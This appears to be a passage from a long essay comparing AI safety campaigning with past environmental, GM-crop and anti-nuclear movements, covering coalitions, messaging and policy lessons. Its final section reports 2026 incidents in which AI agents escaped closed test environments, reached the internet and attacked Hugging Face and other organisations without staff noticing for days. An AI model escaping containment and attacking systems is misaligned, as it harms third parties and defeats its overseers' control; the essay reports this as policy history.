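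This is good news for campaigners who want to discuss both kinds of harm. But Hoes and Gilardi measured what individuals worry about after reading a few headlines, and their experiments don't show which harms a law would cover. A legislature short of time may pass only one bill, even if people can easily worry about both harms.

Longer conversations may change minds more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The event included a two-sided conversation and questions. The median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe loss of human power rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20 per cent of self-described experts lowered theirs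 and none raised it. The audience had chosen to come and was already far more worried than the general public, so the same event might not persuade a more typical audience.

### Environmentalists and trade unions

The United Auto Workers was among the first donors to Earth Day. Its president, Walter Reuther, reasoned that car workers breathed the same air as everyone else, and he wanted the industry to build cleaner cars. But by 1977 a recession had put many of the union's members out of work, and it joined the carmakers in asking Congress to delay limits on exhaust fumes. The union changed its position because its members had more to lose than before, not because environmentalists had lost the argument about pollution.

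The worst dispute over jobs concerned the northern spotted owl, which lives in the old forests of the Pacific Northwest. In 1990 the federal government listed it as threatened, and the next year a judge stopped most timber sales in its habitat on national forest land. Logging towns blamed environmentalists for lost jobs. Machines and exports of unprocessed logs had been cutting sawmill jobs for years, but it was much easier to be angry about a court order. In the 1992 election campaign George H. W. Bush warned that Al Gore would leave the country "up to our neck in owls".

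Later alliances were more formal but had the same weakness. In 2006 the Sierra Club and the United Steelworkers founded the BlueGreen Alliance to campaign for jobs in clean industries. The Laborers' union left in 2012 because other groups in the alliance opposed the Keystone XL oil pipeline, which would have given the union's members work.

AI campaigners have an advantage with most unions because slowing AI down would protect many workers' jobs. Construction unions are an exception because their members build data centres. A campaign that opposes every data centre could lose these unions, as the BlueGreen Alliance lost the Laborers, even if the unions would have supported safety tests for AI models.

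### The environmental justice movement

Large environmental groups also had trouble with people who should have been allies. In 1982 the state of North Carolina began dumping soil contaminated with toxic chemicals in Warren County, where most residents were Black. Police arrested more than 500 people who tried to stop the trucks. The protest failed, but it helped start the environmental justice movement, which campaigns against the concentration of pollution in poor and non-white communities. In 1987 a church commission found that race predicted the location of commercial hazardous waste sites better than income did.

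In 1990 activists from this movement wrote to the biggest environmental organisations, accusing them of ignoring such communities and of having almost no people of colour among their staff and leaders. The organisations promised to do better, but change was slow. In 1994 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to consider how their decisions affected poor and minority communities. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

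AI safety is open to a similar complaint. Transformer notes that the field includes few of the people AI has already hurt, such as women humiliated by fake sexual images and content moderators in Nairobi who view traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour. The Seismic poll found that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, yet few women hold technical jobs in the field. Alex McCoy of Humans First argues that the people most affected should lead because they "are going to fight the hardest".

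The Warren County case supports him on that point. But if Heninger is right about mission creep, taking up social justice later also tied the big environmental groups more closely to the Democrats. AI groups can reduce this risk by recruiting people affected by AI to decide what an AI law should do, without taking positions on everything else those people care about.

### The "Freeze AI" walkout

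On 20 October 2026 a new organisation called Irreplaceable led a national walkout that tried to unite people with very different worries about AI. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions had founded the group that August, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). The group wanted a freeze on AI development so that the public and Congress could set rules. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) lists jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety as planned topics for speeches in Boston.

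The walkout's web page also featured extinction prominently. Irreplaceable quoted AI researchers who fear it, then said that people would not sacrifice their jobs, neighbourhoods, privacy or lives to make AI companies richer. The quotations served mainly to show that the companies were reckless, while the everyday harms gave people a personal reason to join.

Rallies took place across 50 cities and campuses, but about two dozen people came to the one outside OpenAI's office. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported dozens of people at the state university campus in Purchase. Nobody seems to have published a national total, but if these rallies were typical, one or two thousand people took part. Organising so many events was an achievement for a group that was two months old.

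PauseAI's march about extinction in London in November 2026 drew at least several hundred people to a single place. McCoy had predicted otherwise, telling Transformer that talk of extinction would never bring hundreds of people to a protest, and that the protests that matter would be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. London is a big city and PauseAI had been building its British branch for three years, so the turnout is weak evidence that extinction is the better message. It does suggest that a broader message won't draw large crowds by itself.

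Irreplaceable says the list of partners had grown from 18 groups to 22 before the walkout. They included Women's March, the feminist group UltraViolet, National Nurses United and Schools Drop ICE, which opposes the federal immigration enforcement agency. None of the 22 was a well-known conservative organisation. The Sunrise Movement, another partner, campaigns for a Green New Deal, and that name alone lowered support for climate policies in the rural West. Irreplaceable also collects donations through ActBlue, the platform that Democratic candidates use.

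This does not make the demand itself partisan, and the planned sites included universities in Arkansas and Oklahoma. But a Republican student who wanted to freeze AI would have had to march with groups that oppose her party on almost everything else. If voters learn about a freeze mainly from these groups, the research on party cues suggests that many Republicans will not support it.

This could weaken Irreplaceable's *Our Plan*, which aims to make AI an unavoidable issue in the 2028 election and get binding rules in force by the start of 2030. A law that passed with only Democratic votes would be as vulnerable as the Inflation Reduction Act was. The plan sets aside 2027 for building a wider coalition, including parents and faith leaders, so there is still time to invite conservatives.

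### Conservatives and neighbours of data centres

Many conservatives already oppose the AI companies, but mostly separately from the left. Steve Bannon and several evangelical leaders signed the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. That September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced AI systems to a federal testing programme before release. Conservative campaigners share the left's anger at powerful technology companies, but they would not join a left-wing climate rally, and they talk more about children, family, faith and human dignity than about inequality or the climate.

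The bill from Hawley and Blumenthal suggests that left and right can support the same law without joining the same coalition. Each side could make the case to its own voters, who would hear it from people they trust. The two campaigns would need to agree on little besides the wording of a bill. Reaching that agreement would still be difficult, since each might accept a weaker law that satisfied its own supporters.

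Local campaigns against data centres attract supporters from both parties more easily. Neighbours who want to stop a particular building do not need to agree about immigration, or even about AI. This helps to explain why the side favouring restrictions won almost every local ballot measure on data centres in November 2026, even though the parties agreed on very little that year. One sign at the OpenAI rally read "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

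Campaigns against data centres can introduce AI safety groups to people they would otherwise never meet. They do much less to improve safety directly, because a company that one town turns away can usually build in another. They also don't seem to weaken party loyalty much, since most Republicans who disliked data centres still voted Republican.

### Sherman's side roads

John Sherman, the video producer who wants ordinary people to speak about AI, is mainly worried about extinction but thinks campaigners must "take side roads" to that subject. He told Transformer that they should seek out people who are concerned about their children or about data centres. The article illustrates this with an imaginary family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about AI at his office, a data centre is going up behind the school, a teenager spends hours on ChatGPT, and an older daughter wants to leave college to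 work in construction. Each of these concerns could lead the family to distrust AI companies without believing in superintelligence.

Social Change Lab similarly argues in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* that the risks of AI often feel too abstract or distant to make people angry. It also says a movement has to connect local grievances, such as wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, to the larger danger.

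The main objection comes from Anton Leicht, who expects extinction risk to drop out of whatever laws such a movement wins. Transformer replies that extinction already ranks last among the public's concerns, so it may need other causes to get it onto the agenda. But California, New York and Illinois already have laws that deal with the most dangerous AI systems, and experts and legislators got those laws passed without much help from a mass movement. AI safety could therefore lose some of this progress if politicians come to see AI as a matter of children and electricity bills.

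Some remedies for the everyday harms of AI would also make a loss of control less likely, so how much a campaign would lose by stressing everyday harms instead of catastrophe depends on which harms it chooses.

| Worry | A law that might satisfy it | Likely effect on the risk of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots harming children | Age limits and safer settings | Very little, since companies could train the same models |
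| Job losses | Retraining, or notice before layoffs | Very little |
| Electricity bills | Data centres pay the full cost of their power | Small, by making computing more expensive |
| Cyberattacks | Compulsory tests of hacking ability before release | Larger, since an AI that escaped control would probably need the same skills |

Cyberattacks look like the best indirect route to regulating AI's other dangers. People already fear them, AI agents have already broken into companies' systems, and a regulator that can block a model for being too good at hacking could later block one for other dangers. The EPA used the Clean Air Act in roughly this way when it applied a law written for smog to greenhouse gases. But the EPA reversed course in 2026, which shows the weakness of this approach. A later government can more easily give up powers that Congress never clearly granted for that purpose.

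A campaign could also make protection against catastrophe a condition of joining, as the health care coalition did with its programme. Irreplaceable has promised a "legal wall" against AI that puts humanity at risk, alongside protection for workers and families. Its partners would face a hard choice if Congress offered to protect workers and families but not to build the legal wall. A nurses' union that had won good rules for AI in hospitals would have little reason to reject them because the law didn't also address superintelligence.

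## Do the lessons hold for a technology whose worst harm has not happened?

Most of the lessons hold, but several need changing. Environmental campaigners in 1970 fought damage that people could already see, while AI safety campaigners want to prevent a loss of control that has not happened and some experts doubt ever will. Earth Day is therefore hard to copy closely. Still, the public may not wait for a disaster before supporting restrictions. European protesters stopped governments from approving new genetically modified (GM) crops in the late 1990s, although nobody had shown that the crops harmed anyone. Germany closed all its nuclear power stations after an accident in Japan. Both restrictions lasted, and there is a good case that both were mistakes.

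### Visible smoke and an unseen risk

In Outside's *The First Earth Day Changed the World*, Denis Hayes recalls that the 1970 organisers had "nice discrete problems with nice discrete solutions." People could see smoke coming from a chimney, so they knew whom to blame, and a filter or a sewage plant would improve their own town whatever the next town did.

Loss of control over AI is different in each of these respects. Nobody can photograph it, no town is more exposed than another, and engineers do not yet know how to keep a system far more intelligent than people reliably under control. These differences weaken the case for letting every town choose its own agenda, as Gaylord Nelson did, because a local committee would have nothing to inspect or repair. The Clean Air Act is also a weaker model for AI, because it set deadlines for cutting pollutants that anyone with the right instrument could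 measure. Lawmakers can set deadlines for AI tests and audits, but a company might meet all of them and still build something dangerous.

Other lessons become more important, such as finding speakers in both parties, since voters cannot check the danger for themselves, and building institutions that can survive long periods of public boredom. Cleaner air gave voters a reason to keep the Clean Air Act, but if an AI law prevents a catastrophe, voters will see no improvement. After a few quiet years, they may conclude that the danger was never real.

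Scientific disagreement makes it harder to rely on experts alone. Climate scientists spent years building a consensus that reassured policymakers, as *Notes from the other existential risk* points out, and AI safety advocates may not have time to build one. But AI campaigners have one advantage that climate campaigners lacked. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement about extinction, so it would be awkward for their companies to pay for a campaign denying the risk.

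### Few companies and large benefits

Billions of people cause climate change, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI. This strengthens the case for pressuring particular companies and their employees, and it makes the ozone treaty a better model than a climate treaty.

This advantage may not last. Many companies release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and modify. In July 2026, people in the field generally thought these were three to six months behind the best closed models (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*). Researchers at GovAI, an AI policy research centre, argue that preventing dangerous development becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They want societies to prepare for harmful AI as well as try to prevent it.

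Climate campaigners resisted similar advice for years. Al Gore wrote in 1992 that believing people could adapt to almost anything was "a kind of laziness", and changed his mind only in the 2000s. By then, flood defences and other preparations had fallen far behind. AI campaigners could avoid that mistake by supporting preparations such as better computer security, although none would help much if the worst predictions came true.

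The expected benefits of AI make it harder to win support for restraint. According to the same essay, nobody claimed that fossil fuels would cure cancer, but AI developers do make that sort of promise. The lesson of Bill Clinton's failed energy tax, that a policy is easy to attack when ordinary people can see what they lose, therefore applies even more strongly to AI. A campaign can limit what people lose by seeking to restrict only new, more powerful models and leaving people the ones they already use. But the companies promise the biggest benefits from the new models, so patients hoping for a cure might still object.

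### Speed and rivalry between countries

The Clean Air Act gave carmakers about five years to cut exhaust fumes. AI companies release new models every few months, so precise limits in a law could be out of date before they took effect. This weakens the case for giving a regulator little discretion, as Congress did in the 1970s. An AI regulator would need more freedom to change its rules, and industry would have more opportunities to influence it.

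The faster AI develops, the more important it is for campaigners to have a bill ready before the public becomes alarmed, as the history of Britain's Climate Change Act suggests. The slow effects of the first Earth Day are less comforting, because a campaigner who expects superintelligence within five years cannot wait for today's schoolchildren to reach voting age.

Competition between countries is probably the most serious difference. An American pause in AI development could let China take the lead. Senators disagreed about this at a hearing in September 2026 (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). National laws on testing and reporting can survive this objection because they need not slow a company down much, but a one-sided pause probably can't.

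The nuclear freeze movement is more useful here than Earth Day. Like AI safety campaigners, its supporters wanted to prevent a catastrophe that had not happened, though Hiroshima had already shown them what one bomb could do. Randall Forsberg asked the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze their nuclear arsenals together, and she correctly expected this to be more popular than asking America to disarm alone. Lovely reports that the freeze won nearly all of its ballot votes, which covered about a third of the American electorate, and that religious groups were among its most important supporters.

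A rival country's position can change too. Climate campaigners long considered China an obstacle because it refused binding targets, but it now makes more than 80 per cent of the world's solar panels. This is only mildly encouraging for AI, since China could make money from solar panels but would have to give up money to pause AI development.

### How Europe stopped approving GM crops

Scientists make a genetically modified (GM) crop by inserting genes, often from another species, into a plant. American farmers adopted GM soya and maize quickly in the late 1990s. European activists had been questioning the technology since the 1980s, but most people had hardly heard of it.

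In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread from cattle to people, after assuring the public for years that beef was safe. This gave Europeans a reason to doubt officials who said a new food was harmless, although the disease had nothing to do with genetic modification. Later that year American exporters shipped GM soya to Europe mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not avoid it. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced they had cloned a sheep called Dolly, and many people found the news unsettling. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition to GM crops rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain.

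Campaigners made good use of this mood. They blocked ships carrying GM soya, dressed as superheroes to occupy offices of the American seed company Monsanto, and destroyed crops in test fields. Few people took part, and there seems to have been no march of tens of thousands, but reporters covered the protests eagerly. Newspapers wrote more about GM food and became more hostile to it. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Sabotage made trials more expensive, though companies also had less reason to test crops that Europeans did not want to buy.

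Supermarkets gave way to campaigners against GM food before the European Union did. Friends of the Earth and other groups handed leaflets to shoppers and lobbied the chains directly. In March 1998 the British chain Iceland decided to remove GM ingredients from its own products, and by the spring of 1999 other big European supermarkets and food manufacturers had followed. The change was easy for them because they could still buy ordinary soya and maize, and GM food offered shoppers almost no benefit. A boycott of AI would be harder to organise, since people use AI for many purposes and often like it.

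National governments then restricted GM crops when the European Commission would not. Austria and Luxembourg banned a type of GM maize in 1997 although the EU had approved it. Campaigners had allies in office by this time, including Green ministers in France and Germany. In June 1999 five countries, including France and Italy, had enough votes to block new approvals and announced that they would do so until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM products. The EU never passed a law suspending approvals, so people call this a de facto moratorium. It ended in May 2004, when the Commission allowed imports of a GM sweetcorn.

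The division of power between the EU and its member countries helped the campaigners a great deal. A group that failed in one country could try another, and once several countries had their own bans, companies preferred a common European rule even if it was strict. American states play a similar role for AI, but pressure for a common rule there could lead to weaker regulation. Strict European countries could block an approval, whereas Congress can override strict states, as the AI industry wants it to.

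### What became of the GM rules

Restrictions continued after the moratorium ended. The EU required labels on GM food, and in 2015 it let member countries ban the growing of GM crops without proving harm. More than half did so. By 2018 European farmers grew GM crops on less than 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States, although Europe still imported GM soya for animal feed.

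In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the same strict rules applied to newer gene-editing methods, which can make a small change to a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. The EU has now relaxed the rules for such plants. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament adopted rules meant to give farmers easier access to them (European Parliament, *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture*, 2026).

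The new regulation divides gene-edited plants into two categories. If a plant has only a few changes, and ordinary breeding could also have produced them, officials will treat it much like any other plant. Plants with more extensive changes stay under the GM rules and still need a risk assessment and an authorisation. According to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, plants that tolerate weedkillers or make their own insecticide cannot qualify for the easier category, and the rules will apply two years after they enter into force. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti note in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that farm animals and microorganisms still have no equivalent route. Opponents think the EU has gone much too far, and a statement in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) accused the Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers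 and breeders.

The campaign against GM crops had lasting success in shaping policy. It began with small protests, and a quarter of a century later it still limits what European farmers can plant. But scientists have not found that approved GM foods are more dangerous to eat than ordinary ones. When the economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies in 2014, they found that GM crops had raised yields by an average of 22 per cent and reduced pesticide use by 37 per cent. The gains were larger in poor countries than in rich ones, so Europe probably lost less than these averages suggest. Mark Lynas, a British environmentalist who had helped to destroy GM crops in the 1990s, publicly apologised for it in 2013.

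Some opponents of GM crops cared more about Monsanto's power over farmers than about food safety, and evidence that the food is safe does not address that concern. But a ban on growing GM crops was a clumsy way to limit one company's power, because it also kept out crops that universities and small firms might have developed.

### Nuclear power in the United States

American campaigners against nuclear power won a less clear victory, because reactors were already in financial trouble. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, interest rates rose, and construction took longer and cost more than utilities had planned. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered in the second half of the 1970s.

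Protests against nuclear power were already large by 1977, when police arrested more than 1,400 people who had occupied the building site of a nuclear plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, and researchers have not established that it killed anyone, but roughly 200,000 people attended a rally against nuclear power in New York that September. Regulators also demanded expensive changes to reactors that utilities were still building.

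Protest and cost both worked against the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island. Its owner announced it in the 1960s at a price of less than $100 million. After Three Mile Island, regulators required a plan to evacuate people living near each reactor. Local politicians, under heavy pressure from residents, declared in 1983 that nobody could evacuate Long Island safely and refused to take part in one. The finished plant cost about $6 billion and never went into commercial operation.

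Campaigners caused some of these costs by demanding stricter rules and delaying construction, but bad management and high interest rates contributed too, and their effects are hard to separate. Cost has remained a problem even without mass protests. Two reactors that opened in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate. The American movement helped stop new construction, but it closed few working reactors, and nuclear power still provides almost a fifth of the country's electricity.

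### Nuclear power in Germany

The German campaign had an early local success. In 1975 farmers and wine growers occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, near the French border, and thousands of others joined them. The reactor was never finished. Many activists from this movement helped found the Green Party in 1980. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 spread radioactive fallout over parts of Germany, the Social Democrats also decided to give up nuclear power. The two parties governed together from 1998 to 2005 and passed a law to phase out the country's reactors.

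Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of Germany's reactors in 2010, a decision worth an estimated €73 billion in extra profits to the energy companies. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Huge crowds protested in Germany, and the Greens were about to do very well in an important state election. Merkel, a physicist who had defended nuclear power, quickly shut the oldest reactors. That summer the German parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close the rest by 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, after a short delay caused by the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. By then, a majority of Germans told pollsters they opposed the closure.

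Cost mattered much less in Germany because the reactors were already built and profitable. The campaigners' main advantage was having a party in parliament, the Greens, with whom larger parties had to compete for the minority of voters who cared intensely about nuclear power. American campaigners had to work through state regulators, courts and local governments instead.

### Deaths and emissions from coal

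Closing a reactor is dangerous if a coal plant replaces it. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from German power plants to estimate how the plants would have run if the reactors that closed after Fukushima had stayed open. They found that coal and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity. In the first version of their study, in 2019, they estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year and that the closures cost society about $12 billion a year. In the version published in 2022, they lowered their estimate of the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, but still attributed most of the cost to deaths from air pollution.

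The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato (2019) estimated that Germany and Japan could have prevented about 28,000 early deaths and 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions by reducing coal instead of nuclear power between 2011 and 2017. Neither government had proposed such a cut in coal, so these figures are more a measure of the missed opportunity than a forecast.

Fossil fuels had replaced reactors in the United States as well. When the Tennessee Valley Authority closed two nuclear plants in 1985 over safety problems, coal stations replaced nearly all the lost power. The economist Edson Severnini (2017) found that average birth weight then fell by about 5 per cent in the places where pollution rose most.

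Supporters of the German phase-out can reasonably reply that the coalition that first agreed to close the reactors also introduced generous subsidies for renewable energy in 2000. The subsidies created a large early market for solar panels and helped make them cheap everywhere. If the anti-nuclear movement deserves some credit for that, its overall effect on the climate might be positive. But the government could have paid for solar panels and closed its coal plants before its reactors. Coal pollution killed people in Germany every year, while the country had no accident remotely like Fukushima in more than fifty years of nuclear power.

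Campaigners against GM crops and nuclear power were good at drawing attention to a technology's dangers, but much worse at considering the dangers of whatever would replace it. AI campaigners can make the same mistake. Delaying medical research causes deaths, even if nobody can say whose. AI campaigners can answer this objection better than the GM campaigners could, because many leading AI researchers share their fear and because human extinction would be irreversible. This is a good argument for pausing development of the most powerful systems, but not for restricting software that reads X-rays.

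### What AI campaigners have taken from the GM protests

In 2023 a researcher who had taken part in AI protests studied the GM campaigns to see whether protest could bring about an American pause in AI development. Drawing on the literature and a survey of six historians, the researcher found several reasons for hope, including that small protests had changed public opinion and that campaigners had beaten a rich industry. The researcher still thought a pause was unlikely in the near future, because AI protesters had hardly any political allies, whereas the GM protesters had Green ministers.

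The study advised AI campaigners to talk less about probabilities and more about injustice. Opponents of GM crops attacked a company they called "Monsatan", while AI protesters carried slogans such as "10% chance of extinction is too high" and tended to blame the arms race. The study also recommended an alliance with artists, who had their own copyright dispute with AI companies.

Some of this is out of date. The researcher thought the AI industry was spending less on lobbying than the biotechnology industry had, and biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million in the United States between 1998 and 2003. By August 2025, the industry-backed political group Leading the Future had over $100 million. AI safety campaigners have also gained allies, including Bernie Sanders. In a companion piece to the study, the same researcher estimated that protest had raised the chance of Europe's GM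 moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points and of Germany's nuclear phase-out by 10 to 30. Both estimates are educated guesses, and the German one was based on only a few hours of research.

One AI safety advocate objected that such examples could do damage. The advocate wants governments to allow most AI but stop anyone, anywhere, from building a few extremely dangerous systems. Politicians who only want to calm voters will not write such a rule, because they don't need to understand which systems are dangerous. On this view, campaigners should tell officials to listen to experts instead of trying to frighten them with public anger.

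The GM case supports this objection. European governments restricted a method of breeding regardless of the resulting plant's traits, often against the advice of their own scientists. Germany did something similar with nuclear power. In May 2011 the government's reactor safety experts reported that German plants were fairly robust, and the government closed them anyway. An AI law written with as little regard for evidence about risk might burden a hospital that uses AI while a company went on training its most dangerous model in private.

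Officials who understand a problem do not always act on it, as the long American delay over acid rain showed. The ozone treaty is a better example of officials acting on what they understood, but even there a consumer boycott had come first. A law passed under public pressure could require a review every few years, which would make mistakes easier to correct, but each review would also give the industry another chance to weaken the law.

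### Accidents as openings for policy

An accident can open the way for a policy that had been stuck for years, as the Santa Barbara oil spill and the Cuyahoga River fire did in 1969, but it rarely decides which policy follows. Fukushima led Germany to close its reactors, but American regulators approved two new ones in Georgia less than a year later, and Britain went ahead with plans to build more. The accident threatened Germany no more than Britain, but Germany had an organised anti-nuclear movement, a party that stood to gain votes and a phase-out law that Merkel had only recently weakened.

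*Notes from the other existential risk* borrows a similar idea from the writer Roman Krznaric, who thinks rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and ideas ready to use. Climate campaigners could point to many disasters, such as Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and the floods in Pakistan in 2022, but governments did far less than the problem required. The essay argues that AI safety now has ideas but lacks a broad movement.

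### The escapes of AI agents in 2026

AI had its own accidents in the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Perrigo reports that OpenAI's staff had not directed the attack and did not notice it for several days. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had also reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Nobody died, but AI safety advocates had been warning about this kind of event for years.

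Members of the House of Representatives responded within days with a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI, and Democratic Senator Chris Van Hollen asked the company to give federal security agencies access to information about its models. At a hearing later that month, Hawley suggested making developers pay for damage their systems cause. A legal group sued OpenAI in California to stop its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit."

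Starting an investigation is much easier than passing a law. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) notes that Congress has long been reluctant to regulate technology companies. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and safeguards over three years, but Congress did little about it.

The industry responded at least as quickly. Days after the news, many technology companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter urging the government not to ban open-weight models. OpenAI and Google added their names later. Dozens of companies led by the chipmaker Nvidia also formed a coalition to build open-source tools for cyber defence. Others played down the incident on the grounds that OpenAI had deliberately switched off some of the model's safeguards for the test. Klonick (2026) argued in *The AI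 That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about a rogue AI was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. The GM case is a reason to take that warning seriously, because European governments also wrote rules in a hurry after an alarm.

The incidents did not cause a change in opinion like the one in Europe between 1996 and 1999. Support for more regulation was already high, and by October it had risen only slightly. PauseAI's surge of new supporters in Britain came in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, not in July. The 2023 study of the GM protests had pointed out that a symbolic act can mobilise people as well as a disaster can, and gave a strike by AI safety researchers as an example. Coxon's resignation may have had more effect because he had something to lose, but it also came after two months of news about escaped agents, so nobody can say which mattered more.

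European officials already had a law to use. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on advanced models, and in October it sent both companies requests for information. Stanciuc reports that formal investigations could begin in December or January, with possible fines of up to 3 per cent of annual sales. But the act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests, so Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it covers them. The Commission may be able to argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their own research. If that argument fails, the EU will have to decide whether to change the law while people still remember why it matters.
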